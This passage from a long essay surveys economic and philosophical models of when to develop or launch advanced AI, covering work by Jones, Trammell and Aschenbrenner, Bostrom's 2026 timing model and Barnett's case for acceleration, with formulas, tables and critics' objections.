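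So two planners who agree about the danger, the growth and the goal could disagree about whether to run the AI for four years or forty. Growiec and Prettner found a similar divide in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where the danger rises with consumption. When the curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and faster growth increases that tolerance.

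Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central macroeconomic estimate of the curvature, which in Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI and an 8% risk. But the evidence for such estimates comes from the choices of people at familiar levels of wealth, not from anyone with 55 times today's consumption. Trammell has also questioned the fixed ceiling. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so the ceiling may rise as people invent new products. If so, growth is worth more than a curvature of 2 suggests.

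The risk rates are even less solid, and Jones calls them "completely made up". If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping value is five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. At 10% growth, the AI is worth switching on only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year.

Even the figure of six is open to question. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. The planner with logarithmic utility would then run the AI for 55 years at a total risk of 42%, and would accept starting at a 2% yearly risk. With a curvature of 2, the change is smaller, and the planner would run the AI for seven years at a total risk of just under 7%.

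### When AI also extends life

More consumption is not the only thing people hope to get from AI. Jones's second model includes longer lives, and it changes the choice: the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once, and mortality may fall to 0.5% a year. The highest acceptable risk is

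1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI).

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, but a halving of mortality raises the limit to about 30%. Jones explains that lives saved from disease are in the same units as lives lost to AI, so they don't lose value as people get richer. (Bostrom's 2026 model applies diminishing returns to extra years of life as well.)

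Longer lives account for most of that limit. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of mortality. After both reductions, future years of life add up to 50 without AI and about 67 if AI halves mortality. A 25% risk of extinction would lower the expected total from 67 to 50, so the planner would accept that risk even if consumption did not change.

If AI raises only consumption, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls and the future gets more weight, in line with Bostrom's conclusion from 2003. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90% in Jones's example. This is partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. But even if a fixed number of people are born each year, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk for AI that doubles how long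 people live.

These high figures depend on a now-or-never choice. The planner compares a world with AI to one where mortality stays at 1% forever, though ordinary medicine might well reduce it within a few decades. Delaying AI gives up its benefits only for as long as the delay lasts. Jones acknowledges this limit and writes that it may be optimal to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

### Growth without AI, and the option of waiting

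The first model assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI and that nobody can make AI safer. These assumptions favour using AI and using it immediately. Tom Houlden relaxed both in an online commentary, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*.

If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, AI adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction would destroy a richer future. In the nearly logarithmic case with 10% growth and a 1% risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With a curvature of 2, the planner no longer runs the AI.

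Houlden then considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with an AI that raises growth to 30%. The pause helped only when the curvature was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%. More cautious planners gain less from a pause because they would run the AI only briefly, so a lower yearly risk reduces their total risk only slightly.

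Longer pauses can be better. Houlden first found that planners with higher curvature should not pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The code had stopped at an answer that was better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The corrected version produces pauses in some cases where the original had none.

In Jones's second model, the best delay depends heavily on whether AI reduces mortality. Suppose the curvature is 2, nothing else threatens humanity, and the launch risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth each year, as in Binder's example. If AI raises growth to 10% but doesn't change mortality, the best delay is about 22 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If AI also halves mortality, the best delay is only six or seven years, when the risk is still about 5%.

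In the second case, the first year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.46 percentage points. The safety work that Anna and Ben disagreed about would lower it by 0.5 points, so this planner would narrowly favor waiting the year.

### How much to spend on safety

People can also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks what share of national income should go towards making it less dangerous. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), mostly because people cut back on ordinary activity in response. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

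How much people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

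The best share is lower under some of the alternative assumptions, at 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable and 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

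The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. Still, the calculation shows that a government can have reason to make large sacrifices for safety even if it does not care about the distant future, provided the sacrifices work. The Covid comparison suggests that these sacrifices can include lost output, which slower AI development would also involve.

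Gan's model gives customers' losses and the probability of a catastrophe as separate results, which avoids putting a price on risk. He leaves the regulator to weigh one against the other.

### Wealth as a route to safety

In Jones's model, people accept risk in exchange for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for passing quickly through a dangerous period. In their model, growth also reduces risk, because richer people pay more for safety. Their argument holds under precise conditions, one of which concerns the curvature of utility.

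Their planner chooses only how much consumption to give up for safety, not how fast technology advances. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. At first people are poor and give up nothing, so the risk rises with technology. Later they can spare some consumption, so x falls and the risk falls with it. Economists call this rise and fall with wealth a Kuznets curve.

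Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if β is greater than α and the curvature is above 1. The first condition means that putting all the extra output from better technology into safety would lower the risk. If the curvature is only 1 (logarithmic utility), people value further consumption so much that the yearly risk falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain in the end. The curvature that makes Jones's planner switch off a risky AI early therefore also makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society spend enough on safety to survive.

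The benefit from speed is modest in their worked example. It assumes 2% growth, a curvature of 1.5 and a current risk of about 0.1% a year, which together give humanity roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If the advance itself carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Launching superintelligence at a 10% risk would far exceed that threshold, so it would do more harm than good unless it also made humanity much safer afterwards.

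The argument weakens further if the danger comes from trying new things. A passage in the 2025 version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, considers the case where running many risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. Faster growth then increases the danger from experiments, so there can be a speed beyond which growing faster is less safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume good policy. In their model, growth makes society safer largely because it brings forward strict rules on dangerous technology, so they are not arguing against regulation.

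### What average consumption leaves out

Jones's main figures describe the average American, but he points out that rich and poor people should want different things from AI. With a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average values it at 13 times their annual consumption and would accept less than 0.8%. A launch with a risk between these limits would expose both people to extinction, though only the poorer one would accept it.

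In the model, everyone also benefits equally from the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would bear the risk without the reward that justified it. The formula also fails for the very poor. With a curvature of 2, it assigns a negative value to a life lived on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly value their lives.

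Future generations don't affect the first model's results, and the main spending estimate leaves them out. Counting one later generation, as large as today's population, raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but he notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify more caution.

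Finally, no planner is in charge. Commenting online on an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that governments may pursue dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, even when they are rich. If so, wealth alone will not bring safety, and the quality of international agreements matters more than average consumption.

Companies have a similar problem, because a laboratory that races ahead keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the danger. Jones expects that, without intervention, companies will almost certainly produce an outcome that could be improved for some people without making anyone worse off. He suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research.

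## The lives of people now alive: Bostrom's 2026 timing model

The planner in Jones's second model accepts far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the length and quality of life the only goal and counts only people who already exist. In 2003 he thought that safety justified almost any delay, but here he finds that waiting more than a few years is rarely worthwhile, even if the risk is high.

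Bostrom told a reader that he would not endorse this goal all things considered. He described it as one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different moral views each hold some seats. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the chance that we live in a computer simulation or the moral standing of digital minds. He thinks they matter but wants to make some simpler points first.

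In his models, catastrophe means the immediate death of everyone, which excludes an AI takeover that leaves people alive. The highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could therefore be higher than the figures below.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare AI development to Russian roulette, as people who want to stop it sometimes do. He points out that someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy, whereas if AI development stops, nearly everyone now alive will still be dead within several decades unless medicine changes radically.

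Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly grows. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, many years of better health follow. Whether and when to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, since the patient may die while waiting for one. In the case of AI, safety research corresponds to the better surgeon.

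### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

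Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

If launching superintelligence carries a 97% risk of killing everyone, people have a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without it, even though everyone dies on the first day in 97 cases out of 100. The highest acceptable risk is lower if superintelligence achieves less. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching would lengthen the average life only at risks below 33%. If each year were also twice as good, launching would be better on average at risks below 67%.

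When a reader took 97% to be an acceptable risk under the model, Bostrom replied that describing it that way would be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy rises as long as the risk is below 97%. It leaves out the option of waiting, treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and doesn't account for how the extra years are distributed.

The same reader had noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation implies that it is better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find horrible. The original gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations, because if it fails nobody is left to have children. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to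 advance is not, even when the numbers are the same. Random killing would also treat survivors and victims very unequally.

### How long to wait

In a more useful model, people choose the launch date. Before the launch, everyone faces a constant yearly risk of death, m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the yearly risk is m₁ = 1/1,400, or 0.07%. Launching today carries a risk p₀ of killing everyone, and safety research lowers this risk at a continuous rate r. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

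Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting would lower it by about rp. The year also has some value in itself, though compared with the 1,400 years at stake it counts for only 1/1,400, which is m₁. On the other side, people may die before the launch. The chance is m₀, and it costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as

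rp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p),

and the moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal, at p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The time it takes to reach that level is Bostrom's formula for the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the launch threshold is a risk of 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. Reaching it takes about eight months from an initial risk of 20% and about 9.4 years from 50%. An initial risk of 5% is already below the threshold, so there is no reason to wait.

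Bostrom's rule has the same structure as Binder's, but it uses each person's own yearly risk of dying, 2.5%, instead of humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes, 0.1%. People who care only about living to see the launch therefore have much more reason to hurry than people who care about the survival of humanity, which continues as new people replace those who die.

The table gives the best delay for several initial risks and rates of safety progress.

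| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at most | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | 93% | now | now | now | now | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
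| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader of Bostrom's paper spotted the slip, and the formula confirms it.)

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the reduction is too small to make up for the people who die during the wait, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is worth waiting until it reaches 1%, which takes less than two years. The wait is longest at intermediate rates, where each year of research still reduces the risk enough to justify the delay, but reaching a low risk takes many years.

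The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but only about 62 million people die each year. An average of 40 remaining years is compatible with the lower figure because most of the deaths come later, when today's population is old. If the death rate in the formula is 62 million out of eight billion, or 0.78%, the launch level drops from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay from an initial risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would be growing older, but this correction still lengthens the delay in that case more than discounting or risk aversion does.

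### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the value of the years themselves. The table follows the case in which risk falls 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | now | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | now | 4.1 years |
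| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The discount rate here represents pure impatience, the preference for having good things sooner, since the model accounts separately for the risk of dying first. By itself, impatience weakens the case for an early launch, because most of the benefit of a long life lies in the distant future. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed today, while the ordinary 40 are worth 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, so they have more reason to protect what they have. If safety never improved, launching would be worthwhile only at risks below about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

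When life after the launch is also better than life now, impatience can shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

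The better life after the launch would be, the shorter the wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate would still wait whenever the risk was above about 34%. The years before the launch would then hardly matter, so they would choose the wait that gave them the best chance of being alive after it.

Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying on the spot. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature γ like the one in Jones's model, applied to years of life. If x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, its utility is

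u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

Bostrom sets risk aversion at γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. If quality of life still doubles, the best delays are longer than they are without risk aversion. When the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is about a year and a half longer, and the risk at launch is 20.6%.

That is still a high tolerance for risk. Someone with γ = 0.26 would refuse the coin toss but would accept the same gamble if the chance of instant death were 40%. Bostrom's range of 0.15 to 0.35 is also well below the curvatures of 1 to 3 in Jones's model, although those apply to money. Nobody has measured how much people value living from 700 to 800. Anyone who values the years they can already expect far more than later ones should wait longer than these tables suggest.

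### Fast to AGI, then a pause

The model so far assumes that developers can launch AGI at any time and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks both assumptions are unrealistic. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they do not know which design AGI will use. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions, add oversight, and use its abilities to help with safety research. He expects this to produce a burst of safety progress that slows once the easier problems are solved.

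In one of his eight scenarios AGI exists today, and the burst looks like this for a system that starts with a 20% risk:

| Period after AGI exists | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Afterwards | 2% | – |

With a 3% discount rate, lives twice as good and γ = 0.26, it is best not to pause if the initial risk is 1%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

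These pauses all end when one of the periods ends. While risk is falling at 70% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. When that rate drops, the same wait does more harm than good. The exact pause lengths, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, therefore largely reflect how long Bostrom made his periods. They illustrate how a burst of safety progress would affect the decision, but they are not evidence that the burst would happen or of how long it would last.

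The burst of safety progress is also a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work until then would cut the risk by 5% a year, or about 23% in total. The first 16 months of work with the real system would cut it by 48%. If people could have AGI today instead, and the initial risk were 20% or 50%, they would do better to take it and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. They would still launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

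At higher initial risks, the best launch date depends on how far off AGI is. With an 80% risk and AGI due in five years, it is 2.2 years after AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI were 20 years away and safety progressed at the same rates, it would be 12.8 years before AGI would otherwise arrive, because two decades of ordinary deaths would outweigh the benefits of the safety work done in that time.

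All this depends on the pause taking place. In the model, people who hurry to AGI can still pause for as long as they like, and catastrophe can happen only at launch. In practice, a developer might reach AGI quickly because rivals were close behind, and then have no time to pause. Even during a pause, someone could steal the system, or the system might do serious harm inside the company. The case for rushing the first stage is much weaker if people expect such problems.

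Bostrom recognizes that nobody directly controls the timing. He finds it most attractive for the leading developer to pause by using up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement body and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. With companies only months apart, a pause of 3.6 months might fit within that lead, but one of 1.3 years would need the others to stop too. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

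### Testing before the launch

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and can also show how dangerous it is. In the models above, people know the risk from the start. Bostrom considers what they should do if they do not know it.

When AGI arrives, the model's decision-makers think its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. Its probability of failing the test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times in five. The test can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

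The average risk starts at 50% and, in the scenario with AGI today, falls to 40% by the first test about ten weeks later. A pass then lowers people's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They decide when to launch based on the results, launching early after a run of passes and continuing to work after failures. In that scenario, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

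Bostrom compares testing with the best fixed pause. In the scenario with AGI today, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work remains more productive in the later years, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are around 3% better off in both cases. The gain would be larger with better tests, and zero if a company intended to launch regardless of the results.

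### The old, the ill and the poor

The best launch time for a person depends on how many years they have left, which varies widely around the average of 40. For someone with five years left, m₀ in the basic formula rises to 20%. With safety progress of 10% a year, that person would gain from an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes four years if it starts at 20%.

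The formula still overstates young people's reason to hurry. The model assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. For people who already have that death rate, waiting a few years would barely raise their risk of dying, though it would postpone any improvement in their lives. Their own risk of death becomes a reason to hurry only decades later, but they may want to hurry sooner for their parents' sake.

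People whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. If success would make someone's life ten times as good rather than twice as good, the best delay in the earlier table falls from 6.7 years to 4.1. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Jones likewise found that poorer people should accept more risk for growth.

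Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. The people who gain most from an early launch are often badly off, so giving them priority shortens the best delay. This argument applies to poor countries too. Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average years left to live but does not close it.

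It is less obvious whether old people count as badly off, since an 85-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. Bostrom doubts that past years should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a child of 10 and an adult of 20 who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years.

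On another view, a life is essentially complete at about 70, and further years add little. The best delay would then be much longer, because superintelligence would offer less and a failed launch could deprive young people of their years before 70. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people underrate later years because they associate them with pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

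In his prioritarian argument, Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without AGI. Ranking them by how they would fare if the launch failed gives a different answer. Of the people killed, ten-year-olds would have had some of the shortest lives, so a prioritarian who wanted above all to protect people from the worst fates would have a reason to delay the launch for their sake.

### Children, grandchildren and the end of the world

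Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people care about things that quality-adjusted years do not capture, such as their children's happiness, the world not ending and, for some, living in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for family can favor either waiting or hurrying, since a grandmother may want to wait for her grandson's sake while he wants to hurry for hers. He expects these effects to roughly cancel out. He added that an AI might explain the world better than anyone does now. He said the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write.

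That reply leaves out living people's wish for humanity to continue, which a person-affecting view can count because it is an interest of people who already exist. One reader tested how much this wish might matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk would be about 6% instead of 18.6%. They would no longer launch immediately in any of the cases in Bostrom's basic table, and every delay would be at least four years longer.

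The commenter habryka was harsher and called it "sociopathic" to base such a decision solely on existing people's welfare. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments are closer to caring about present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and even run up debts for their descendants to pay. He also defended working out what a single moral view implies, as he had done with the impersonal view in 2003.

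People's real concern for the future probably lies between these positions. Another reader quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about human extinction did not consider it uniquely bad. But people who hold that view can still care a good deal about extinction, and the 10% calculation shows that even a modest concern changes the answer. Some readers welcomed the paper, including Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development.

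### Whose operation is it?

Kulveit objected that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas the decision about AI seems to fall to a planner who adds up everyone's years of life and schedules the operation. Bostrom denied this, replying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that the same analysis can inform voters, companies, governments or whoever ought to decide. He thinks the processes that settle the matter will probably be less than ideal anyway, so he is more interested in how people might want to influence them.

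But the surgery analogy fits badly, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, while a launch would also risk the lives of young, healthy people who oppose it. A favorable average across humanity would not mean that they had consented.

Häggström makes consent one of his main objections in *Full speed ahead!*. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to support what he considers the most momentous action in human history, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He finds Bostrom's silence on the point "shockingly elitist". He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of overriding them because they misjudge their own interests.

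Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers come away with a case for rushing to superintelligence, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out the consequences of one moral view. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states this restriction in his title, repeats it in the text, and disclaims policy advice. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, and he conceded to Kulveit that people will plausibly quote him without it.

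Häggström picks an extreme result when he notes that an immediate launch at a 95% risk is sometimes best in Bostrom's models. This happens in the basic model when safety makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the same situation is never to launch, even if life afterwards would be ten times as good.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence, people now alive would have a safer treatment and much less reason to accept the risks of developing superintelligence. Several readers felt that Bostrom had treated this possibility as an afterthought. He models the effects of a medical breakthrough but does not estimate how likely one is.

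In Bostrom's calculation, mortality drops to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI is available, before anyone launches it. With AGI today and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. It grows to almost 15 years if the discount rate is also cut from 3% a year to 1.5%. With the lower discount rate and an initial risk of 80%, it is 34 years.

If people became confident that the breakthrough would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face roughly the same risk of death as they would from waiting less than ten years today.

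Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but he notes that technical progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would take a long time to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed this up, which he sees as another reason to place any pause as late as possible. He also models the opposite case, in which weaker AI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build new biological weapons. If mortality doubled to 5% a year, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

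Readers also suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, a death during a delay may not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of a person to revive them, but hardly anyone signs up.

### The 1,400 years

A reader complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that using a million or a billion years instead would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is high. He denied that his fuller models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, would always favour an immediate launch if people could live for a billion years.

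Bostrom's basic formula supports his claim. If people never died after the launch, m₁ would be zero and the launch level would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. From an initial risk of 50%, the best delay would still be about nine years. The length of life after a successful launch soon stops mattering because it scales both the gain from waiting, which is a better chance of getting that life, and the loss from dying before the launch.

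A smaller gain in lifespan would change the results more. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80, the launch level would be under 10%, and the best delay from an initial risk of 20% would be seven years instead of eight months. The case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence extending life by a lot, but not on any particular number of centuries.

The argument also depends on the treatments reaching nearly everyone. Bostrom leaves aside who would benefit most from AGI, apart from the effects of timing. Suppose a tenth of humanity could expect to live another 1,400 years and the rest still had 40. Average remaining life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and an immediate launch would increase it at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer.

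Survival also does not guarantee a life worth having. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that a launch could leave the powerful in permanent control, with large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. In Bostrom's models, every launch that does not kill people makes their lives longer and usually better. Death is the worst outcome in these models, but centuries of servitude would be worse. Even a small chance of such servitude would be a reason to wait if waiting made it less likely.

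## Present benefits and AI successors: Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom worked out what follows from caring only about people now alive, but he did not endorse that goal. Matthew Barnett comes much closer to endorsing it, and he thinks the world should speed up AI development for two reasons. First, people alive today could soon gain a great deal from AI. Second, even if humanity died out, AI systems might fill the distant future with a valuable civilisation of their own. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

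Barnett has a business interest in this debate. In April 2025, he, Besiroglu and Erdil launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy "as soon as possible" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*). All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, according to Fortune. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise ordinary jobs, and its customers are the leading AI labs, according to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*. A long pause would presumably reduce its sales. But Barnett was already arguing against a pause in 2024, before the company existed, and his arguments need an answer regardless of his business interest.

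### Benefits that people can foresee

AI that can do scientific research might bring new medicines and much greater wealth within the lifetimes of billions of people. Nobody can confidently predict how today's decisions will affect the world millions of years from now. Barnett concludes that the foreseeable benefits should usually determine whether to delay or accelerate AI, as they do when a government approves a drug or builds a railway.

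Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he values living people "to a substantial (though not overwhelming) degree", and that he would probably refuse a cure for ageing if it raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. In Bostrom's simplest model, people who cared only about their average life expectancy would accept that trade.

Barnett is much harsher about giving every possible future person significant weight. With more than 10²³ of them in the calculation, the eight billion people now alive count for almost nothing. He calls this weighting a "ghastly moral stance" and would reject it even if AI were more dangerous than he thinks. But people can care about future generations without counting each possible life as equal to their own. One of Bostrom's readers, for instance, supposed that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them.

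In an exchange with a critic, Barnett supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, in return for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Even if a two-year pause reduced the risk by the same amount, about 1.6% of people would die during it, which is still more than one percentage point. The critic accepted that a pause is bad for someone who gives no weight to future lives and expects it to cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But he expected a bigger cut, so their disagreement on this point was about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

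Elsewhere Barnett argues from the size of the risk rather than from how much a delay would reduce it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he suggests that delay is probably bad for existing people if the chance of extinction is below one in three. He takes that figure from Jones's model with logarithmic utility, which leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. If a year of safety work cut the risk by a tenth, from 15% to 13.5%, it would save, on average, nearly twice as many people as die in an ordinary year. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help living people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

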